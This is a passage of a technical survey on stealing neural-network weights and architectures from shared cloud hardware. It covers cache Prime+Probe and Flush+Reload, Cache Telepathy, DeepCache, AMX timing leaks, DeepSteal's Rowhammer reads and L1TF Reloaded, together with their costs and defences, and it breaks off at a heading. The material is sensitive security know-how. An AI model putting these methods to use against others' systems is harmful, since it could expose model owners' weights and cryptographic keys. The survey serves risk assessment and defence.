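Once on the victim's server, an attacker can monitor the shared L3 cache with a method called Prime+Probe. The attacker fills one small part of the cache, known as a set, with its own data and later times its reads of that data. A slow read means that another program has used the set in the meantime, but the attacker can't tell from this alone which program it was.

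Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) deal with this problem in the group's second paper, *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*. They measured 11.5 background accesses per millisecond to an average cache set on Cloud Run, about 40 times as many as on a quiet laboratory machine. Waiting until early morning did not help, because the servers were just as busy between three and five.

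This noise made the existing methods too unreliable and too slow. Before an attacker can watch a cache set, it has to find which of its own memory addresses map to that set, and a typical Cloud Run server had 57,344 sets. Methods that almost always worked in the laboratory succeeded between 3% and 56% of the time on Cloud Run. The best of them would have needed about 14.6 hours to find addresses for every set, but Cloud Run cut off requests after an hour at most.

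The researchers made the preparation much faster, which also made it more reliable because other tenants had less time to disturb the measurement. Their method covered the whole cache in 2.4 minutes on average. The victim's code ran a loop whose rounds all took nearly the same time, so it used the cache at regular intervals, while the background traffic had no such pattern. The researchers found the relevant cache sets by looking for this regularity with frequency analysis, which can also pick out a steady tone in a noisy recording.

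The victim was a container that signed messages with ECDSA, a common digital signature method. Each signature requires a new secret number, called a nonce, and an attacker who learns enough bits of several nonces can calculate the private signing key. The researchers chose an outdated version of the cryptographic library OpenSSL that ran different instructions depending on whether a bit of the nonce was 0 or 1, a difference that was visible in the cache.

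The researchers attacked 52 pairs of co-located containers and picked up a signal in 47. From these 47 they recovered a median of 81% of the nonce bits (68% on average), and about 3% of the recovered bits were wrong. An attack took 19 seconds on average, not counting the time needed to get placed beside the victim.

The secret was thus cryptographic key material, not part of a machine-learning model. The attack recovered 68% of the bits in ten 571-bit nonces, or about 485 bytes, in 19 seconds, a rate of roughly 25 bytes per second. At that rate, copying the 16 GB reference model would take about 20 years. Even this estimate overstates what the attacker could do, because the attack works only if the victim's use of memory depends on the secret, and ordinary neural-network code reads its weights in the same order whatever their values. The order and timing of those reads can instead reveal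 the size of the network's layers.

### The dispute over practicality

Cloud providers have long doubted that such attacks matter outside the laboratory. In *From Colocation to Exfiltration*, Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2025) write that providers particularly doubt that an attacker can get onto the same machine as the victim or overcome the noise. Microsoft calls its placement algorithm nearly impossible to predict. According to Zhao and colleagues, AWS explicitly rules out Prime+Probe attacks on the last-level cache as impractical in its security documentation for EC2.

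The experiments refute both doubts for Cloud Run. The researchers used ordinary accounts on Google's production servers, amid other customers' real traffic, and recovered most of the secret in under half a minute.

The weakest part of the demonstration is the victim's outdated version of OpenSSL, since current software would not have leaked its nonces this way. That weakness doesn't affect the findings on placement or noise. The fix in newer versions also gives model owners little comfort, because developers of cryptographic libraries have learned to write code whose memory use does not depend on the secret, while machine-learning software is generally written for speed.

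It is less certain how far the result applies to AWS and Azure. Zhao and colleagues expect their techniques to work on any modern Intel server with the same kind of L3 cache and think both clouds may be vulnerable, but they attacked only Cloud Run. In 2015, İnci and colleagues recovered RSA keys, another type of cryptographic key, through the L3 cache on AWS's EC2. Their method depended on an older cache design and on large blocks of memory that many containers can no longer request. AWS had some reason to consider that attack obsolete, but the Cloud Run experiments show that a change of hardware can stop one method while the cache still leaks information.

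### How much of this applies to a GPU server

A company that serves a model from a rented GPU typically starts a VM and leaves it running for weeks or months. The studies of 2009, 2015 and 2024 all used machines without GPUs, so none of their success rates applies directly to such a VM.

Some differences favour the company. The Cloud Run attack depended on launching hundreds of containers at once, which is cheap because Google charges little or nothing for idle ones. GPUs are far more expensive, and 800 H100s would cost about $5,500 an hour at the price Holori listed for an eight-GPU server. A stable VM also gives an attacker fewer opportunities, because the company isn't constantly starting new copies that the attacker could land beside. If other customers have already rented the remaining GPUs on the server, nobody else can get in until one of them leaves.

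Other differences favour the attacker. If a victim runs for months, the attacker has months to attempt co-location and, once in place, enough time for even a 15-hour cache preparation. GPU servers probably form smaller pools than ordinary ones, and Varadarajan and colleagues found co-location easier in smaller data centres, where every trial produced at least one match. Fractional GPUs also make attempts much cheaper. At the price quoted earlier for AWS's smallest G6f machine, 20 of them would cost about $4 an hour, compared with about $2 for the 20 small VMs that Ristenpart and colleagues launched at a time.

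The Cloud Run result is most relevant to small models that run on CPUs in serverless containers. The owner of a model on a fractional GPU, or on one GPU of a shared server, can't count on the scheduler to keep a patient attacker away. The attacker's odds of landing on the same machine could be anywhere between those of the simple launch, which depends on luck, and those of the targeted launch, which almost always succeeds.

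Sharing a server with the victim also helps an attacker less if the GPU does most of the computation. Monitoring the processor's L3 cache then reveals mainly how the serving program prepares inputs and sends instructions to the GPU. To get the weights, the attacker would need a different method, such as L1TF Reloaded, which reads another VM's memory, or an attack on the GPU itself.

### Real thefts and RAND's priorities

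None of these studies reports a co-resident program stealing a model from a real company. The Cloud Run researchers took secrets only from containers they controlled. Ristenpart and colleagues got their programs placed beside commercial demonstration servers, but they had started those servers themselves through free trial offers. A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence of safety, because a Prime+Probe attacker only times reads of its own data, which leaves no entry in the victim's access logs.

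The best-known model leaks happened in simpler ways. RAND knows of at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and possibly a second, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Both companies had already given the models to outsiders, Meta to researchers and Mistral to early customers, so a thief did not have to break any isolation between tenants.

RAND's study of how to secure model weights covers 38 routes to theft, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. For each route, the study estimates how feasible an attack is for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. These estimates do not show how often such attacks happen.

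RAND indicates its priorities by sorting defences into five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. The first two include strong passwords, multifactor authentication and email security, which make it harder to steal an employee's credentials. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company that has reached only the second level, and makes them a main concern of the third. At the third level, it also recommends dedicated devices for the weights. It recommends confidential computing only at the fourth level, which is meant to stop attackers that include many of the leading state-sponsored groups.

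By this order, stolen credentials and insiders deserve attention before hostile neighbours. The ranking is only indirect, and RAND drew it up for developers of frontier models, which often fill whole servers. It still makes sense for a smaller company on shared hardware, because a thief with a valid login can download the complete weights without any of the work described above. A hostile neighbour can also log in and copy the model if the signing key stolen through a cache is one the company uses to authenticate its staff or software.

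## Reading a network's structure from a shared CPU cache: Cache Telepathy and its successors

A neural network's pattern of memory use depends on the size of each layer, though it does not ordinarily reveal the weights. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) showed that a program on another core of the same processor can work out most of the layer sizes. The attack applies to models that run on a CPU rather than a GPU, as much of Facebook's and Amazon's machine learning did at the time.

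### Counting blocks

A network spends most of its time multiplying matrices, and the matrix sizes depend on how its layers are designed. In a fully connected layer, the weight matrix has one row for each input and one column for each output. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image. Software usually converts this operation into a matrix multiplication too, with sizes that depend on the number and width of the filters and the size of the image.

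Large matrices do not fit in the cache, so libraries such as the open-source OpenBLAS and Intel's MKL cut them into blocks that do fit and process the blocks in nested loops. One routine copies a block into a buffer and another multiplies it. The block lengths are public for OpenBLAS. The researchers found MKL's by supplying larger and larger matrices and noting when the number of loop iterations rose by one.

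The cache holds a program's instructions as well as its data. When the victim runs one of these routines, the routine's instructions enter the cache, and a neighbour can detect this by timing its own reads. These timings reveal how often each routine ran and how long each round took.

Suppose a layer multiplies a 3,136 × 576 matrix by a 576 × 256 matrix. On the researchers' machine, OpenBLAS used blocks of 512, 256 and 24 for the three dimensions. For the two longer block lengths, it avoids a tiny leftover block at the end by making the last two blocks equally short. These take less time than full blocks, so the attacker can estimate a dimension as

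length = (blocks − 2) × block length + 2 × (short time / full time) × block length

| True dimension | Block length | Blocks counted | Range from the count alone | Short time / full time | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,136 | 512 | 7 | 3,073 to 3,584 | 0.5625 | 3,136 |
| 576 | 256 | 3 | 513 to 768 | 0.625 | 576 |
| 256 | 24 | 11 | 241 to 264 | not used | 256 |

Network designers often choose a multiple of 64 for the number of filters, and the last estimate is 256 because it is the only such multiple in the range. If the previous layer had 64 filters, each filter in this one covers 576 / 64 = 9 points, so it is 3 × 3. The first dimension, 3,136, corresponds to an output of 56 × 56 points.

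Real timings are noisier than this. The method also cannot give an exact value when a dimension is no more than twice the block length, because there is no full block to compare with the short ones. For one layer with a true dimension of 784, the researchers could measure only a range of 524 to 1,536. They narrowed such ranges by requiring each layer's output to fit the next layer's input.

Some networks also have shortcuts, which add an earlier layer's output to a later layer's. The addition lengthens the pause between two multiplications, so an attacker can tell where the shortcut ends. This method worked in the first of the four kinds of module in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, but not in the last two, where the pauses were too short.

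### How far the search shrank

The researchers tested ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older image-recognition network without shortcuts, on a four-core Dell workstation. Attacker and victim ran as separate processes on different cores under one operating system, so the attack did not have to cross a VM boundary. The workstation also had far less background activity than a busy cloud server. The table gives the number of possible architectures that remained, as Yan and colleagues reported in the 2020 version of their paper.

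| Network and library | Before the attack | With shared memory | Without shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, OpenBLAS | 5.4 × 10^12 | 16 | 16 |
| VGG-16, MKL | 5.4 × 10^12 | 64 | 1,936 |
| ResNet-50, OpenBLAS | 6 × 10^46 | 512 | 512 |
| ResNet-50, MKL | 6 × 10^46 | 6,144 | 5.7 × 10^15 |

The starting figures depend heavily on which layers are counted. The 2020 version counts only the five distinct layers of VGG-16, while the 2018 version counts all 16 and arrives at more than 10^35 possibilities. Both assume that the attacker already knows the number and types of layers. The number of remaining candidates is more informative because it determines how much work the attacker still has to do.

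The attack recovered no weights. To get a working copy, a thief would have to train a network for each candidate architecture on the victim model's outputs and keep the best one. Yan and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $2,000 for VGG-16 and $74,000 for ResNet-50 with OpenBLAS, assuming two GPU-days per candidate at $3 an hour. For ResNet-50 with MKL, it would cost over $884,000 even with shared memory. The thief has no realistic chance in the last case in the table, because MKL handles small matrices with a simpler loop that the researchers could not follow without shared memory.

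### When the cloud stops sharing memory

Two programs that load the same library have identical copies of its code. To save memory, an operating system or hypervisor can keep one physical copy and let both programs read it, which is called page deduplication. An attacker can then use a method called Flush+Reload to remove a piece of the shared library from the cache, wait, and read it again. A fast read means the victim used that piece in the meantime.

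If the provider disables deduplication, each program has its own copy at a different physical address. The attacker then can't learn how the victim has used its copy by reading its own, so Flush+Reload fails. According to Yan and colleagues, most cloud providers had disabled deduplication for security reasons by 2020.

Disabling deduplication does not stop Prime+Probe, the method from the Cloud Run experiments, because it needs only a shared cache. Its recordings are noisier than those from Flush+Reload, but the researchers filtered out much of the noise by looking for the regular timing of the loops. With OpenBLAS, Prime+Probe then worked as well as Flush+Reload. Cache Telepathy therefore does not need shared memory, although shared memory improves its results when the victim uses MKL.

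### Networks compiled into their own programs

Both versions of the attack require the thief to have studied the victim's matrix library. Some companies instead use a compiler that turns a trained network into a standalone program, with code generated for each layer, so there is no common library to share or to study in advance. Amazon and Meta have used such compilers for models on Intel processors.

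Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *DeepCache*, found that these programs leak in another way. To make good use of the cache, the compiler arranges each layer's loops according to the layer's type and size, so the layer produces a characteristic pattern of cache use, repeated a characteristic number of times. The researchers trained neural networks to extract the pattern and the number of repetitions from noisy Prime+Probe recordings, then looked for the closest match in a database of known layers.

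The researchers collected 372 layers from 30 public image-recognition models and kept the two victim models, VGG16 and ResNet18, out of the training data. They compiled the victims with either TVM or Glow and ran them on an Intel desktop processor. Using the shared last-level cache, they identified 95% to 100% of layer types and 93% to 100% of the settings within layers, such as filter size.

Attacks through the small L1 cache reduced the possible ways to connect the layers from more than 10 million to 16 for VGG16 and 80 for ResNet18. Overall, they were less accurate than attacks through the last-level cache, even though L1 is usually easier to monitor. Some of Glow's code moved enough data to fill the whole L1 cache between two measurements, which made every layer look alike, but the last-level cache was large enough to preserve the pattern. A private L1 cache therefore doesn't protect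 a customer from this attack if the last-level cache is shared, as it is on some sizes of AWS instance.

DeepCache recognises layers by matching them against a database instead of calculating their dimensions. A layer missing from the database can at best be matched to a similar one. The thief can add more layers by compiling them with the same public software, but the database is least likely to already contain unusual designs, which are the ones most worth stealing.

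Liu and colleagues recovered the order in which the compiler stores the weights, but again not the weights themselves. Compilers rearrange weights so that the processor can work on several at once. A thief who obtained the raw bytes through some other attack would need this order to reconstruct the matrices.

### Timing that depends on the weights

Recent Intel server processors have a matrix unit in each core, called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), that speeds up machine learning. Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found in *THOR* that the unit multiplies faster when more of the numbers are zero. A program with 1,000 multiplications took 54,005 processor cycles on average when none of the numbers in one matrix were zero, 45,953 when half were and 38,747 when all were.

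An attacker can find out which of a network's weights are zero by sending the model chosen inputs and timing its answers. A non-zero input makes the answer slightly slower if the matching weight is not zero, but doesn't affect the timing if the weight is zero. One measurement is too noisy to show this difference, so the attacker combines many, each with a different random mixture of zero and non-zero inputs.

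The researchers attacked a neural network with a single layer and 64 hidden weights. They classified 60% of the weights correctly after five minutes and all of them after 50 minutes. The attacker needed no shared cache and saw only how long the model took to answer, not the answers themselves. The attacker's program ran on the same server as the victim, though possibly on a different core. An attacker on another server would have to measure the same small timing differences through network delays.

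Cache Telepathy and DeepCache detect which addresses the victim uses and when. In ordinary network code, the weights do not affect either, so an attacker cannot learn any of them this way, no matter how long the attack runs. On AMX, however, how long the same instruction at the same address takes depends on the weights, so an attacker who times it learns more about them with every measurement.

It also calls for a different defence. Cryptographers protect keys with constant-time code, which runs the same instructions and uses the same addresses whatever the secret is. AMD's *TDXRay*, a security bulletin about side channels in encrypted VMs, recommends this approach to developers and treats these leaks as outside what AMD's encryption is designed to prevent. Ordinary network code already runs the same instructions and uses the same addresses whatever its weights are, but it still leaks on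 AMX because the variation arises inside the multiplication.

The attack has so far recovered only 76.8 bits per hour, each showing whether one weight is zero. At that rate, finding the zeros among the reference model's 8 billion weights would take about 12,000 years, and the thief still wouldn't know the values of the other weights. Few weights in an ordinary trained network are exactly zero, so the pattern is informative mainly for networks whose owners have removed weights to save computation. The researchers did not show that the method works on a network with several layers, where each layer's input depends on the previous layer.

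The same group found a second leak in AMX. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes how the unit powers down in stages when idle. A multiplication takes about 50 cycles when the unit is fully powered and up to 20,000 after a long pause. A program that takes turns with the victim on one core can therefore time its own multiplications to tell whether the victim has just used the unit. In a test on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to a few of its specialised parts, the researchers identified the chosen part every time. The choice reveals something about the input but nothing about the weights. AWS reserves whole cores for ordinary instances, which prevents other customers' programs from taking turns with the victim on a core.

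Other recent attacks on language models also target information other than architecture. *MoEcho* (2025) uses CPU caches to measure how much work each of a model's specialised parts, or experts, receives. It finds the order in which the experts run by removing shared pages from memory and timing how long they take to reload. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) reconstructs the text output of a model running on a personal computer.

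### Defences and their cost

Changing the matrix library helps little. Yan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to stop dividing matrices into blocks, because multiplication would become very slow, and they expect simpler blocking to hinder the attacker only slightly. They also suggest making matrices smaller through quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits. But a quantized matrix has as many rows and columns as before, so quantization would hide its dimensions only if the library then used longer blocks.

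Dividing the cache between customers is more effective. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology can reserve part of the last-level cache for each program, so that neighbours no longer push out each other's data. Each program then has less cache, which slows it down. Yan and colleagues expected this to be a good trade-off but did not measure the slowdown. The provider has to set up the division, and Liu and colleagues note that customers cannot easily apply such defences themselves. On AWS, a customer can instead rent an instance large enough to have a last-level cache to itself, or pay the surcharge for a server without other customers.

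None of this stops the attacks on AMX, which do not use the cache. The differences that depend on zeros are clearly measurable only when the AMX unit has partly powered down, so Dizani and colleagues propose always keeping it powered. In their measurements, this raised power consumption by 2.6% to 12.3% and did not reduce speed. Always keeping the unit in its lowest power state would also make its wake-up time uniform, but Kalyanapu and colleagues measured a 35% slowdown.

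The operating system can hide one program's use of AMX from the next by resetting the unit whenever it switches programs. Kalyanapu and colleagues found that this raised power use and reduced speed by less than 2% at fewer than ten switches per second, but raised power use by 11.6% and reduced speed by 30% at close to 1,000. Constant-time code would slow a mixture-of-experts model far more. A model that normally uses two of its 16 experts would have to run all of them, which could take eight times as long.

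Intel confirmed both findings. In June 2024, Lenovo released firmware that addresses the most serious variants of the power-state leak, but Dizani and colleagues could still detect zeros on a Lenovo server running that version.

### What a stolen architecture is worth

VGG and ResNet were public long before anyone read their structure from a cache, so researchers could check their answers, but a thief would gain nothing by stealing these models. For a company that fine-tunes a published model, these attacks matter mainly because they could reveal which model it started from. The thief would then need to steal only the company's changes. A thief may be able to identify the original model more easily from the fine-tuned model's answers or the company's marketing.

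A company with an original design has more to lose, but the evidence that another program on the same hardware could steal it is weaker. Neither Yan and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Transformers also rely on matrix multiplication, so block counting should work on them in principle. But the largest ones run on GPUs, so an attacker monitoring the CPU's cache would see little of the computation.

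## Reading weight bits from neighbouring memory rows: DeepSteal

*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) recovered the values of weights without physical access to the machine. The cache attacks on CPU models had revealed layer sizes, and the attack on Intel's matrix unit revealed which weights were zero. The DeepSteal program ran as an ordinary process beside the victim's. It used Rowhammer to flip bits only in its own memory and inferred the victim's data from which ones flipped. Most Rowhammer attacks instead flip bits in someone else's memory to gain control of a system.

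### How one program's flips reveal another's data

Kwong, Genkin and colleagues had already shown in *RAMBleed* that Rowhammer can be used to read data. Only some memory cells are weak enough to flip. A weak cell that holds 0 tends to flip to 1 if the cells directly above and below it both hold 1, and otherwise tends to stay 0. Other weak cells flip from 1 to 0 when both neighbours hold 0.

Suppose the attacker owns a weak cell of the first type and the cell below it, while the victim owns the cell above. The attacker writes 0 to the weak cell and 1 to the cell below, hammers the rows above and below, then reads the weak cell. If it has flipped, the victim's bit is probably 1; otherwise it is probably 0.

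The attacker can hammer a row that contains the victim's data because software and hardware divide memory differently. The operating system assigns memory in pages, typically of 4 kilobytes, but the chip activates a whole row at a time, typically 8 kilobytes. One row can therefore hold both a victim's page and an attacker's page. When the attacker reads its own page, the chip activates the whole row, including the victim's page.

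Page tables work correctly throughout the attack, since the attacker only requests addresses it is allowed to read. The attack also leaves the victim's data unchanged, so checking the weights for tampering would find nothing.

Kwong and colleagues used this method to steal a key from OpenSSH, a program for remote logins, at 0.3 bits per second. They read only 82% of the bits correctly but could work out the rest because the parts of the key are mathematically related. Their method needed a copy of the secret on each side of the weak cell. OpenSSH makes a new copy for every connection, whereas machine-learning software usually keeps only one copy of the weights. Rakin and colleagues therefore used a page of their own in place of the second copy, as in the example above.

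A weak cell reveals only the bit next to it, so the attacker has to keep moving the victim's weights beside different weak cells. Rakin and colleagues used so much memory that the operating system moved the victim's pages to disk. They then released memory beside weak cells just before the victim needed those pages, so the system loaded them there. To time the release, they used Flush+Reload, the cache method that requires shared memory, to monitor the victim's use of a shared software library.

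### Why the top bits matter most

The attack does not recover every bit, and some missing bits matter far more than others. The networks in the study used 8 bits per weight, enough for the whole numbers from −128 to 127. For example, a computer stores a weight of −79 as 10110001. The table shows what a thief knows about this weight after recovering its bits from the left.

| Bits known | Possible values | Middle of the range |
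|---|---|---|
| None | −128 to 127 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −128 to −1 | −64.5 |
| 10 | −128 to −65 | −96.5 |
| 101 | −96 to −65 | −80.5 |
| 101100 | −80 to −77 | −78.5 |
| 10110001 | −79 | −79 |

The top bit of an 8-bit weight gives its sign, and each further bit halves the range of possible values. A lowest bit of 1 shows only that the weight is odd, which leaves 128 candidates spread over almost the entire range. Without the top bit, even all seven lower bits leave two candidates that are far apart, such as −79 and 49. Rakin and colleagues therefore used a bit only if they had also recovered every bit above it in the same weight.

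### Training a substitute from partial weights

The thief next trains a substitute network with the same architecture. DeepSteal assumes the thief already knows this architecture, for instance from a cache attack. Weights with all 8 bits known stay fixed during training. Weights with only some top bits known start in the middle of the range those bits allow, and the training program moves them back if they leave it. The remaining weights start at random values and can take any value.

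Training minimises the usual classification error plus a penalty:

total loss = classification loss + λ × Σ ‖*W* − *M*‖

Here *W* are the partly known weights in a layer, *M* are the midpoints of their ranges, and the sum runs over all layers. The factor λ is small, so the penalty pulls weights towards their midpoints, but the training images still determine where they end up. The researchers removed both the penalty and the limits for the last few passes.

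Adding the penalty to the classification error during training raised the accuracy of a substitute for ResNet-18 from 78.8% to 86.3%. Both results used the same bits, stolen in 3,000 rounds of the attack.

### What the attack recovered

The victim's networks ran in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, on an Intel Core i5-4570 desktop processor with DDR3 memory. The researchers used a GPU for training, but not to run the victim's models. About 71% of the memory's pages contained at least one weak cell, although only 0.017% of all cells were weak. In a separate test on four memory modules, they read random bits with 95.7% accuracy.

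DeepSteal's main example was ResNet-18, a model with 11 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker had 4,096 of the training images, about 8%, and never saw the victim model's outputs. One round of the attack took about four minutes, most of it spent hammering some 3,000 rows. After 4,000 rounds, the attacker had recovered about 90% of the top bits and every bit of 55% to 63% of the weights.

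The researchers also made adversarial inputs, images with small changes that cause a network to misclassify them. They designed these images using the substitute and tested them on the victim. The table gives the results when they used only the top bits, and the shares of recovered bits from Rakin and colleagues' slides.

| Rounds | Days | Top bits recovered | Substitute's accuracy | Agreement with victim | Victim's accuracy on adversarial inputs |
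|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (architecture only) | – | 0% | 73.2% | 74.3% | 61.3% |
| 1,500 | 3.9 | 60% | 76.6% | 77.6% | 50.4% |
| 3,000 | 7.8 | 80% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 8.1% |
| 4,000 | 10.4 | 90% | 89.6% | 91.6% | 1.6% |
| Full access to the victim | – | 100% | 93.2% | 100% | 0.0% |

The stolen bits closed most of the gap between an attacker who knows only the architecture and one who has the whole model. They helped even more with adversarial inputs, which worked almost as well as if the attacker had designed them on the victim model. Adding the lower bits didn't improve the ResNet-18 substitute, so an attacker can get most of the benefit from about one-ninth of the network's bits.

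The same method worked about as well on the larger ResNet-34, where it took 17.4 days. It was less effective on VGG-11, where the substitute reached 84.6% accuracy even with the lower bits included, compared with 90.0% for the victim model. The victim model also still classified 17% of the adversarial inputs correctly.

These accuracies depend on the thief's training images as well as the stolen bits. With 1% of the training set instead of 8%, the ResNet-18 substitute reached only 71.2%, slightly below what a thief would get with 8% of the images and no stolen bits. The attack would therefore be much less useful to a thief who lacks the owner's kind of data, which may be the reason the model is valuable.

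The benefit also depends on how hard the task is. On German traffic signs, a thief who knew only the architecture could already train a substitute with 98.7% accuracy, so the stolen bits could add almost nothing. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the bits raised the substitute's accuracy from 32.8% to 59.8%, compared with 69.7% for the victim model.

### The leak rate

The ResNet-18 results imply a leak rate of about 8.7 bytes per second, more than 200 times the rate at which Kwong and colleagues read the OpenSSH key. Rakin and colleagues gave priority to the top bit of each weight, and in 10.4 days they recovered 92% of the top bits and 68% of the others. That is 0.92 + 7 × 0.68 = 5.68 bits per weight, or 7.8 megabytes for 11 million weights.

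Copying the 16 GB reference model at this rate would take about 58 years. If the owner had compressed the model to 8 bits per weight, recovering the same share of its bits as in the experiment would still take 21 years. A thief who reached 20 servers running the same model could divide the work between them, but copying the full 16 GB would still take almost three years.

Small adapters are more exposed. The 264 MB adapter would take nearly a year to copy and the 8.3 MB adapter about 11 days, if they were in the processor's main memory and not only on a GPU.

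Rakin and colleagues give VGG-11 as having 132 million weights, 12 times as many as ResNet-18, yet 4,000 rounds took less time on VGG-11. They may have attacked a much smaller version of VGG-11, since the standard one is designed for larger images. This makes it somewhat uncertain how the rate changes with model size, but the estimate for ResNet-18 doesn't depend on the size of VGG-11.

It leaves out the preparation, in which the attacker must first find the weak cells in the victim's memory modules. Kwong and colleagues needed 34 hours to find enough of them for their key, and an attacker would have to start again if the provider moved the victim to another server.

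### How much of this carries over to the cloud

The demonstrated attack requires the attacker and victim to share an operating system. The attacker uses that system to move the victim's memory pages to chosen locations, and times the process through a software library they share. Unrelated cloud customers normally have separate VMs, and AWS reserves memory for each ordinary VM, which prevents a neighbour from forcing that VM's pages to disk.

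An attacker in another VM would need a new way to bring the victim's weights beside weak cells, and the two customers' data would have to be in neighbouring rows. DeepSteal is a more direct threat where a hosting company's customers run code in containers on one rented machine. Even there, it cannot reach weights that are only in a GPU's memory.

The attack would also be hard to hide from an owner who monitors response times. It uses up the machine's memory about once every four minutes for ten days, and each time the victim has to wait for its pages to return from disk. Kwong and colleagues point out that a program can also lock its secret pages into memory so that the operating system can't move them to disk.

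Servers commonly use ECC memory, which the desktop processor in the study does not support. ECC corrects single flips, but each correction slows the read so much that Kwong and colleagues could detect flips by timing reads. On a server with DDR3 ECC memory, they read 0.64 bits per second with 73% accuracy. DeepSteal would probably work less well with that many errors. Its substitutes for ResNet-18 lost little accuracy when up to 10% of the stolen bits were wrong, but Rakin and colleagues did not test higher error rates.

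### Newer memory and later attacks

No one appears to have published a repeat of DeepSteal on DDR4 or DDR5, the successors to DDR3. Rakin and colleagues argued that DDR4 would not stop the attack, because bit flips in DDR4 also depend on neighbouring data. DDR4 chips are designed to detect hammering and refresh the threatened rows, but attackers can evade this with more complicated access patterns. The researchers expected the attack to take about as long on DDR4 as on DDR3.

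Later work supports part of this argument. *Fundamentally Understanding and Solving RowHammer* (2022) describes an attack that flipped bits on all 40 DDR4 modules its developers tested. In *ECC.fail*, Kamadan, Wang and colleagues carried out the first complete Rowhammer attack on Intel servers with DDR4 ECC memory. An early test flipped bits on only one of ten DDR5 modules, but *TFL* (2026) reports that a later attack, Phoenix, flipped DDR5 bits reliably. None of these results shows that an attacker can read weights from newer memory, which also requires flips that are repeatable and depend clearly on the victim's data.

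Research on Rowhammer and AI models has largely turned from reading weights to damaging them. *TFL* alters chosen bits in a language model, and *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) concerns attackers who don't know the weights they corrupt. *FAULT+PROBE* (2024) does aim to recover secret bits. For stealing a large model, however, using Rowhammer to alter a GPU's page tables is more promising, since the attacker can then read memory directly instead of inferring it bit by bit.

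### Repairs and the vendors' response

Kwong and colleagues reported their attack, RAMBleed, to Intel, AMD, Microsoft and others. In *More Information on RAMBleed* (2019), Intel replied that memory modules with Rowhammer protection remain safe and that memory encryption also protects against the attack. The advice on encryption is sound, because an attacker who reads encrypted memory gets only encrypted bits. Rakin and colleagues worried that encrypted environments had too little protected memory for neural networks, but Kwong and colleagues note that AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization can encrypt VMs' memory.

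The advice on protected modules is more out of date. *Memory Band-Aid* (Fiedler, Juffinger et al., 2026) reports that the number of accesses needed to cause a first bit flip fell from about 139,000 in 2014 to about 7,000 in 2025. DDR5 has an optional feature that counts accesses to every row, but researchers have seen flips even on systems that use it. Intel's *Rowhammer* now acknowledges that outsiders cannot easily check protections built entirely into memory chips, and describes newer ones that divide the work between the chip and the processor's memory controller.

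Software could also leave empty rows between different programs' data, so that an attacker's weak cells are never beside the victim's weights, though this would leave some memory unused. Fiedler and colleagues propose limiting how often an untrusted program can access each bank, or section, of a memory chip. They estimate that this would slow realistic programs by at most 9.4%. Current processors can limit only how often a program accesses memory as a whole. When those limits were strict enough to prevent bit flips, some of the same programs took up to 4.3 times as long.

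## Reading another virtual machine's memory: L1TF Reloaded

DeepSteal could read a victim's weights only if the attacker shared the victim's operating system. L1TF Reloaded, which researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and the University of Birmingham disclosed in August 2025, works between separate virtual machines (VMs). It is a transient execution attack, so it recovers data from traces left in the processor's cache. On Google Cloud, a program in one VM used it to take a private key from another, and could have read any other byte of the victim's main memory the same way.

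In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues built the attack from two flaws known since January 2018. Cloud providers had taken measures against both, and each seemed harmless on its own.

### Two old flaws

L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF) affects Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation. An address used by a program in a VM normally goes through two translations. The VM's operating system controls the first, and the hypervisor controls the second, which keeps the VM within its share of the server's memory. If the VM's page table marks an entry as invalid, the processor stops translating and skips the hypervisor's translation. It still checks whether the core's first-level (L1) data cache holds data for the physical address in that entry, and briefly computes on any data it finds.

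An attacker who controls the VM can put any address in the entry, and can therefore read any data on the server that is in the L1 cache of the core running the attacker's code. That cache holds only tens of kilobytes.

Newer processors fix L1TF in hardware. On older ones, software can stop it completely only by turning off the processor's support for the second translation, which makes VMs much slower. Cloud providers chose two measures that slow VMs less. The hypervisor empties the L1 cache before it lets a VM resume (cache flushing), and it never runs two customers' VMs on the same core at the same time (core scheduling). Together these keep one customer's data out of any L1 cache that another customer can read.

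These defenses do not protect the hypervisor's own data. A core's two hardware threads enter and leave the hypervisor independently, so one can be running the hypervisor while the other runs the attacker's program, and both use the same L1 cache. A provider could pause one thread whenever the other enters the hypervisor, but this would slow the machine considerably. *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues, 2025) reports that Linux's documentation called the practical danger "debatable". While it shares a core with the attacker's program, the hypervisor mostly handles the attacker's own records, which are of little interest.

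The other flaw, half-Spectre, lets the attacker choose what the hypervisor loads. Programs often check that a position lies within a list before they read the item there. A processor that expects the check to succeed may read the item before the check finishes, even if the position is far outside the list. In a full Spectre attack, another instruction then leaves a trace from which the attacker can recover the item. Half-Spectre code lacks that instruction, so it only loads the forbidden data into the cache. VUSec, the Amsterdam group behind the attack, notes that such code is still very common because developers do not consider it very dangerous by itself.

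L1TF Reloaded combines both flaws. The attacker rents a VM with two virtual processors, which run on the two threads of one core. One repeatedly calls a hypervisor service whose half-Spectre code loads memory of the attacker's choice into the L1 cache. The other uses L1TF to read that memory before the hypervisor empties the cache. Core scheduling even helps the attacker by ensuring that the VM's two virtual processors share a core.

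The victim's VM can be on any other core of the server. AWS's rule that two customers never use the same core at the same time does not stop this attack, because the hypervisor brings the data to the attacker's core.

### Finding a key in 825 gigabytes

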